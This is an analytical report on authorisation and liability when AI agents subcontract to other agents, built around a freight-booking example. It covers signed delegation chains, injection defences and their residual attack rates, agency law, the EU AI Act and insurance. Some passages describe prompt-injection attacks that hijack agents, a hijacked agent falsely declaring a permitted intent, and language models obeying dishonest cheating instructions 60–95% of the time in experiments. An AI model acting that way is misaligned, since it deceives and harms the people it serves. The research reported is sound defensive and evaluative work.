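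The design rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including replayed requests and a changed beneficiary. In the fifteenth, the researchers altered the hand-off between patient and hospital to include permission to approve the reimbursement. The software that checked the chain accepted the change because the right parties appeared in the right order and it did not compare permissions between steps. The researchers tested this check in isolation, so an outsider would have needed the key that protects the record to exploit the flaw.

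An insider could do much more damage because the agents all used the same secret key to protect the authorisation record, so any agent that could check the record could also rewrite it. In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent raised the maximum reimbursement from €120 to €9,000 and used the shared key to produce a new record, which passed every check, including the insurer's. The key proved that one of the agents had made the record, but not that the patient's agent had.

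Both gaps have known remedies. The patient's agent can sign with a private key that nobody else holds, and the verifier can compare permissions at every step. Prakash's protocol does both, but Prakash has yet to validate it for Agent2Agent workflows that cross company boundaries.

The full set of checks would add too little overhead to matter to a freight broker. The checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network delays, and increased the message from 513 to 3,870 bytes.

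Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) narrow authority more strictly in a third design, *AGENTCAP*. An agent can pass on a permission only for the same action on the same resource. The permission's lifetime and number of permitted uses cannot increase, and the number of further hand-offs must fall each time. Their system rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. They leave delegation between independently run agents to future work.

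That omission matters for the freight booking, which involves three companies with different software and competing interests. The experimenters controlled every agent in these tests. The results show that the cryptography works and adds little overhead, but not that rival companies would agree on what a permission means or bother to check it.

### Signing the result and the hand-off

After something goes wrong, an investigator also needs to know what each agent produced. Prakash's protocol lets the last agent add a signed report of its result and costs. This report is still an attestation, since the agent is describing its own work. The party that hired the agent or an outside auditor can countersign the report, but the protocol doesn't require it.

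In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) make the company that runs the agent responsible for signing its outputs. The company's software takes a digital fingerprint of every output it releases and signs the fingerprint with a key that the language model can never access. If the broker and the carrier later disagree about what the carrier's agent quoted, anyone can compare the disputed text with the fingerprint.

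They also require both companies to sign each hand-off between them. Otherwise, a thief who stole the carrier's key could sign a record claiming that the broker ordered a truck, and could make it look valid by copying the broker's earlier messages. When the broker has to sign too, the thief can't forge the record without the broker's key.

| Test by Liu and Yu | Result |
|---|---|
| 27,000 altered records, across three designs | Verifier rejected all of them |
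| 30 live tasks with a local language model | All verified; average time rose from 771 to 813 milliseconds |
| 1,000 chains between cloud servers in three data-centre zones | All verified, in about five milliseconds each |
| A hand-off signed with only the stolen key | Rejected with two required signatures, accepted with one |

The second signature requires the broker's system to be online at the moment of the hand-off. If the system doesn't respond, the delegation fails. The scheme offers no protection if a thief has both keys or if the two companies collude. It also needs a trusted list of companies and their keys, because otherwise a fraudster could register as a new carrier.

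### Who, what and why

With current designs, a signature is good evidence of who authorised the truck booking, fairly good evidence of what they authorised, and poor evidence of whether the booking served the furniture maker's purpose.

| Question | What a good signed chain establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the booking? | The holder of the furniture maker's key signed the first block, and each later key holder signed the next | Whether somebody stole a key, and which person or company is behind it |
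| What did they authorise? | The permitted actions, the ceiling and the expiry date at every step | Total spending, and permissions that different companies describe differently |
| Did the booking serve the purpose? | At most, what purpose somebody wrote down | Whether this truck was a sensible way to achieve it |

A truck that costs €950 and reaches Madrid two days after the fair closes would pass every check in the first two rows. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity systems for agents will show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it.

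Muruaga's design comes closer than most to checking purpose. Before work begins, the user's side declares which resources and types of action the task needs. Software outside the language model then compares every proposed action with that declaration. It also blocks dangerous combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing someone outside the company.

Muruaga tested this on 609 pairs of an ordinary task and an attack, inserting the attacker's action directly to simulate an attacker who fully controlled the model. The defence stopped every attack that sent data or money out, which succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without it. It cut the success rate of destructive attacks, such as deleting files, from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

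Eighteen attacks still got through. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user's task required, so the software had no basis for blocking them. The carrier's agent could go wrong in the same way, because the furniture maker permitted the booking of a truck. The defence also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. In another set of tests, removing one combination from the list raised the success rate for data theft from zero to 39.9%.

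Stricter checks lowered the agents' task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points if a simulated human could approve some of the blocked actions. Muruaga says that the system can't judge whether a permitted action is the right one.

AgentCap checks one part of purpose by tracing where the details of an action came from. A payment can proceed if the user's instructions name the recipient, but the system blocks it if the name appears only in an email the agent has read. On a standard set of 949 attacks, this and AgentCap's other checks reduced the attacks' success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. AgentCap also has the model declare the intent behind each action, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat that declaration as trustworthy. A hijacked agent can falsely declare a permitted intent.

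### How far the comparison with payments goes

Since 2009, payment messages between correspondent banks have had fields for the customers at both ends. A signed chain similarly carries the first party's name past intermediaries that might omit it, and it is harder to tamper with. BNP Paribas could delete a client's name and forward a message that looked complete, but if an agent deletes a signed block, the chain fails its checks.

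BNP Paribas also had its "satellite banks" send money in their own names, and signatures don't prevent agents from doing something similar. The broker's agent can discard the furniture maker's token and start a new chain on the broker's authority. The carrier then receives a short, valid chain with the broker at the top and has no reason to suspect that the broker is acting for someone else. Brokers often book in their own names for honest reasons, so the carrier can't treat the broker's name as a warning sign.

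A payment message names a customer whom a bank had a legal duty to identify, but a signature in a delegation chain shows only that somebody controls a key. Prakash's protocol even lets a short-lived agent use its key as its whole identity. A front company could therefore validly sign the first block of a chain, and somebody would still have to carry out customer due diligence to learn who owns the company.

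Banks in the middle of a chain also have much less discretion than agents. Bank C in New York doesn't choose the supplier or decide that $50,000 is a fair price for tyres. The broker's agent chooses the carrier, the price and the date, so the carrier can learn very little from the furniture maker's name about whether the furniture maker would approve of those choices.

The names in a delegation chain can also reveal too much. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people they represent. A carrier that sees every full chain could learn which companies use which brokers, then bypass the brokers and approach those companies directly. Distributors withhold their customers' names from manufacturers to avoid being bypassed in the same way.

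### Standards in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the OAuth standard, is discussing many proposals for agents but has not settled on one. In September, its OAuth group held a series of online meetings on whether the standard's assumptions still hold when software acts with little human involvement, and more were planned for October. Flanagan (2026) stresses in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussion by the group doesn't make a proposal a standard. At the IETF's later meeting in San Francisco, agent identity came up in two working groups and in a separate session on tracing delegation.

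Two competing proposals are both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth, according to *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026). A third proposal, AIMS, combines existing standards into a system for identifying agents. In April, Otsuka and colleagues described it as an individual submission whose security section still read "TODO". It has since moved into an IETF working group.

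Other drafts propose fixes to token exchange. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe the actors in a chain. The June version of the draft by Prasad and colleagues describes six ways to preserve and check the list of actors, some of which disclose only part of the list. Partial disclosure could help a broker prove its authority without revealing its customers. The draft expires on 17 December 2026 unless it is renewed, because IETF drafts last six months.

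The US standards agency NIST has so far published general guidance. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for giving agents a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) set out principles for building one in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October.

In April, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that could trace a chain of several agents back to the person who started it, and the proposals since then are still drafts. For now, the furniture maker, the broker and the carrier would have to agree on a token format. Large companies that trade every week could do that, but it wouldn't be possible for an assistant that had just found its broker online.

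## Who is accountable when a subcontracted AI agent causes harm?

Suppose the furniture maker's chairs reach Madrid two days after the trade fair has closed. The furniture maker told its assistant the dates, and the assistant passed them on to the freight broker's agent. But the broker's agent left them out when it hired the carrier's agent, which booked the cheapest truck it could find, for €950. Every signature in the chain is valid, but the furniture maker has lost €20,000 in freight, stand fees and missed orders, and must work out whom to claim from.

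### The law for human agents

If the intermediaries were people, American law would give a fairly clear answer. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the standard summary of the case law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. Both agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Saylor Academy's *Relationships between Principal and Agent* notes that agents often have to appoint agents of their own, with or without the principal's authorisation.

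Section 3.15 of the Restatement lets an agent appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so. This authority can be actual, meaning that the agent reasonably believes the principal wants it to appoint one, or apparent, meaning that the principal has led outsiders to believe the principal wants this. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. A human shipping agent who had hired the broker with permission would be responsible to the furniture maker for the missing dates, and could try to recover the money from the broker. If the broker was an independent business rather than a subagent, responsibility would depend on the contracts between them.

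Third parties may have fewer people to claim from when an agent appoints a subagent. Under Section 2351 of the California Civil Code, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal directly, and the agent who appointed it is not responsible to third parties for its acts. If a shipping agent lawfully appointed a subagent that then failed to pay a warehouse in Madrid, the warehouse could not claim from the shipping agent.

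These rules don't fit software well. According to Kleinberger (2011), a computer program cannot be an agent in law even when it serves as an intermediary. It can't consent to act for anyone, owe a duty of loyalty or pay damages. Cheong, Hua and colleagues add in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law assumes one principal and one agent. But the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the app's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does.

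The law about the people and companies around the software still applies. A court can ask what the furniture maker authorised, and it can hold a company responsible for the programs it uses. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice its chatbot had given a passenger. But section 3.15 protects the principal by making the agent in the middle pay, and here that agent is a program, so the furniture maker has to find a company behind it. That company's standard terms may exclude liability for such losses.

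In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose treating agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent rather than applying it to software directly. They point out that agents mostly act through interfaces that other companies control. The carrier's booking system, for example, could reject any order that lacked a delivery deadline. That check would have prevented this loss at almost no cost, but such checks work only for mistakes that a designer has foreseen.

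### Accept liability or ask again

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, would pass liability along the contracts one link at a time, and no company could excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. The furniture maker would claim from the company behind its assistant, and that company would claim from the broker. The claims would stop with the broker, because the carrier did what the broker ordered.

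The assistant can't watch the carrier's agent directly, so the broker's agent would monitor it and send back a signed report. A trusted third party would certify that the broker monitors properly. This is a relayed check with an auditor added, and an auditor can be too lenient, as FBME's was. In the truck case, the broker's agent might truthfully report that the carrier had booked a truck for €950 but not mention the fair.

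Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a user can't inspect every agent in a long chain, so they propose "liability firebreaks". At these points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority.

Suppose the firebreak applies to the broker's agent, and the broker earns €100 on the booking. If one booking in 200 led to a €20,000 loss, the expected cost of accepting liability would be €100, which is all the broker earns. A broker whose bookings went wrong more often would do better to stop and ask the furniture maker to approve a truck arriving on Thursday. The furniture maker would probably notice that this was after the fair ended on Tuesday.

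People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this "alarm fatigue", and of putting humans into a chain merely to absorb liability. If the furniture maker approves the truck without looking because it is the thirtieth request that day, the furniture maker bears the loss. The other option is only as reliable as the company making the promise, because the agent has no money to honour it.

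The proposal would address this by having an agent's side deposit a bond before it starts work. The job counts as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period and deposits a matching sum. A panel of humans or AI agents can then decide the dispute. A €1,000 bond would cover a twentieth of the furniture maker's loss. If the challenge period began when the carrier confirmed the booking, it might also end before anyone knew the truck would be late.

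### Recording fault at each link

New payment systems for agents, including Visa's and Mastercard's, confirm the agent's identity and the user's authorisation but not whether anyone did the job properly, as de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan observe in *RAILS* (2026). Their alternative has four main steps:

1. Before the work starts, the parties sign a description of the task, including how they will judge success and what evidence they will accept.
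2. The agent and outside systems, such as a delivery tracker, add evidence to a shared record.
3. Several checkers, which may be programs or people, examine the evidence separately.
4. A final decision states whether the agent did the job, who was at fault and how much the customer lost, and then triggers payment or a refund.

If each hand-off in the truck case had its own signed description, the dates would appear in the assistant's order to the broker but not in the broker's order to the carrier. This would clear the carrier and show that the broker had left the dates out. But if the furniture maker had never mentioned the dates, the record would show that everyone had done as asked. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan also let the parties set a minimum standard of evidence, so an agent's own report that all went well might not be enough to release the money.

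Srinivasan (2026) proposes that regulators require such records. The record of each hand-off would have to show which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Most exchanges between agents currently leave no such record, so a court would have no evidence for dividing the blame. Legislators could also hold the developer of the agent that organised the work primarily responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. In the truck case, the assistant's developer would have to pay unless it could produce the message that contained the dates.

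In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes preventing failures by limiting which chains may take on a task. Auditors would test each agent and assign it a level, and a chain could do only work that its lowest-rated member was allowed to do. An agent that delegates would be liable if its subagent broke the rules of the task. These rules would stop a highly rated assistant from lending its status to an unqualified broker. One of the tests is relevant to the missing dates because it measures whether agents respect constraints when their instructions get shorter. In Baxi's earlier work with nine leading models, violations were most common when instructions were around 27 words long, roughly the length of a freight order.

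Baxi's rule rates a chain of agents by its weakest member, which overstates the chain's reliability. If three agents each pass on instructions correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chain passes them on correctly only about 86% of the time. The rule would still rate the chain the same as one of those agents alone.

### What the statutes cover

The EU's AI Act mainly divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers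 of its components, tools and services. The agreement must specify what information and technical help the provider will receive, according to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026).

Most of this does not apply yet. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems.

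Booking a truck is probably not a high-risk use, so recruitment shows the gap better. Suppose a company's assistant finds an outside agent to rank job applicants, and that agent hires another to check references. Article 25(4) works well if people choose suppliers months in advance and negotiate terms. But an agent that picks a supplier in seconds will either have no agreement or accept a standard one that nobody has read. It is also unclear who provides the combined system, since no company designed it or put its name on it. CERRE notes that real supply chains are often more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles, and Srinivasan adds that a deployer may not even know which agents worked on its behalf.

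The Act also relies on regulators and fines, so a victim must look elsewhere for compensation. Agent Liability EU explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets a claimant recover from any of several parties that contributed to the same damage. An injured person would therefore not need to work out which agent failed. But the directive compensates only individuals, for injury and for damage to private property or data, so it does not cover a furniture maker's lost sales.

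California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so the broker couldn't use that defence. But each company in the chain could still argue that another caused the loss, and Srinivasan points out that the law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among them. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act of 2026, would require agents for consumers to keep records of their actions and to work under limited, revocable authorisation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

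### Do people cheat more through AI?

The truck arrived late because of an honest mistake, but people may also use agents to do things they would not do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this. In the basic task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it.

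| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for what the program should report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. The percentages were similar whether delegation was required or optional. An instruction such as "get this delivered as cheaply as you can" resembles the dial, and a company that gives it can later say it never asked anyone to break a rule.

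Participants in later experiments wrote instructions in ordinary language, either for a person or for a language model. In the die task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between instructions to people and to models. In a second task, declaring income for tax, participants asked for slightly more cheating from models. The agents' responses differed more. Human agents followed about 25% to 40% of the instructions for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the models followed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

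These figures suggest that human intermediaries provide a safeguard that software may lack. Suppose a dishonest instruction has to pass through three intermediaries, each deciding independently, and any of them can stop it by refusing. If they are people who comply 40% of the time, the instruction gets through 6% of the time. If they are models that comply 60% of the time, it gets through 22% of the time, and if they comply 95% of the time, it gets through 86% of the time. Three copies of the same model would probably make similar decisions, which would push the last two figures closer to 60% and 95%.

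Warnings against dishonesty reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warning explicitly banned the particular form of cheating and was added to the end of the user's own message. It is hard to write such a ban for every task an agent might receive, and a dishonest user has no reason to add one.

The experiments used small sums and a single step of delegation. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier, so today's models may refuse more or less often. The findings about how people give instructions should stay relevant for longer. In a supplementary study, people who chose agents based on their past reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

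### What earlier chains predict

Banks, exporters and oil insurers have already shown how companies respond to liability for distant parties. If a signed log protects a company in court, most companies will collect logs without checking whether the truck arrived on time. If liability depends on what a company knew, the assistant's developer will be better off not asking whom the broker hires. Large platforms will probably turn away agents from small, unfamiliar companies, as correspondent banks dropped small respondent banks. Some of those agents will then reach the platforms through a larger intermediary, which adds a link to the chain.

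These predictions depend on how closely agents resemble banks and resellers, and one important difference is the cost of checking. In the weather-institute example, the reseller skipped a $14,000 check because it expected to lose only $12,500 in penalties. Software can check a signed permission in milliseconds for almost nothing, so even an expected penalty of one euro gives a company reason to do it. But this applies only to facts that software can look up, and finding out whether a new carrier owns a truck may still take a phone call or a visit.

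Complete records would also make it easier to trace companies far down the chain. In the earlier model, the chance of being traced halved with every link. If logs kept that chance at the manufacturer's 5% for every company, all four would have had reason to check. But someone still has to read the logs, as BIS's backlog of unrated visits shows.

Speed makes verification harder. If an employee takes ten minutes to respond to an alarm, an agent that makes one hand-off every two seconds will have made 300 in that time. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents that act at such speed and make decisions nobody can interpret.

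Agents can also change identity more easily than companies can, so reporting refused buyers helps less. Reporting works only if the evader can't return under a new name. The services that resold access to Claude replaced each account that Anthropic closed. Also, if an evader can approach 100 agents, and each independently refuses 90% of the time, at least one will almost certainly accept.

Finally, an agent has no assets, so a fine can't deter it. The penalty has to fall on a company or a person, and an evader can run a hundred agents through a front company with €2,000 in the bank. The banking and export record is therefore a better guide to problems of ownership, payment and delivery than to problems of permission, which software can check easily.

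### Who should pay?

Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will assign responsibility through existing agency law, product liability, contracts and statutes. Legislators who want a clearer rule can make the deployer liable. The Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* argues that an organisation's legal duties should follow from its decision to let an agent act without human review. By that reasoning, responsibility in the truck case falls on the broker, which put its agent to work, could have tested it on sample orders and earned a fee from the booking.

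The main objection is that deployers often can't see or control what happens further along the chain. The furniture maker is a deployer too, since it uses an assistant. If the carrier's agent had sent the truck through a town where trucks are banned, and the truck had damaged a bridge, a broad rule might make the furniture maker pay for a route chosen by a company it had never heard of. A narrower rule, under which each company answers for its own agent, avoids this but fails when the company responsible has no money.

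Developers usually have more money, and a developer who corrects a fault protects every user of the model. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with developers, who keep a lasting but hidden influence over agents that supposedly serve someone else. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would use product liability and treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American courts have also begun to consider whether a software company can be the legal agent of its customers. In 2024, a federal judge let discrimination claims against the recruitment software company Workday proceed on that basis.

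But a developer doesn't choose the task, the instructions or the other agents in the chain. The model behind the broker's agent might pass on dates reliably until the broker tells it to keep orders under 20 words. It would be hard to prove that the model was defective, and product liability law in many American states doesn't cover purely financial losses like the furniture maker's.

Compulsory insurance deals most directly with agents and companies that have no assets. If every company had to insure its agents before they could accept work, as drivers must insure their cars, the furniture maker could collect from the insurer even if the broker had gone bankrupt. Insurers would also have a reason to charge careless companies more. But they might rely on signed statements about each company's safeguards instead of checking them, as ship insurers did for the price of Russian oil. An insurer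 has a stronger reason to check if it must pay the claims itself than if the signed statements protect it.

The more serious objection is that many agents may fail at once because they run on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 bookings a day with €20,000 at stake in each. If bookings fail independently at a rate of one in 1,000, the insurer pays out about €200,000 a day and can fund this with a premium of €20 per booking. If an update to a widely used model makes every agent drop delivery dates, the insurer owes €200 million for a single day. It could limit how many of its customers depend on one model, but only if it knew which model runs each agent in the chain, including the agents that its customers' agents hire.
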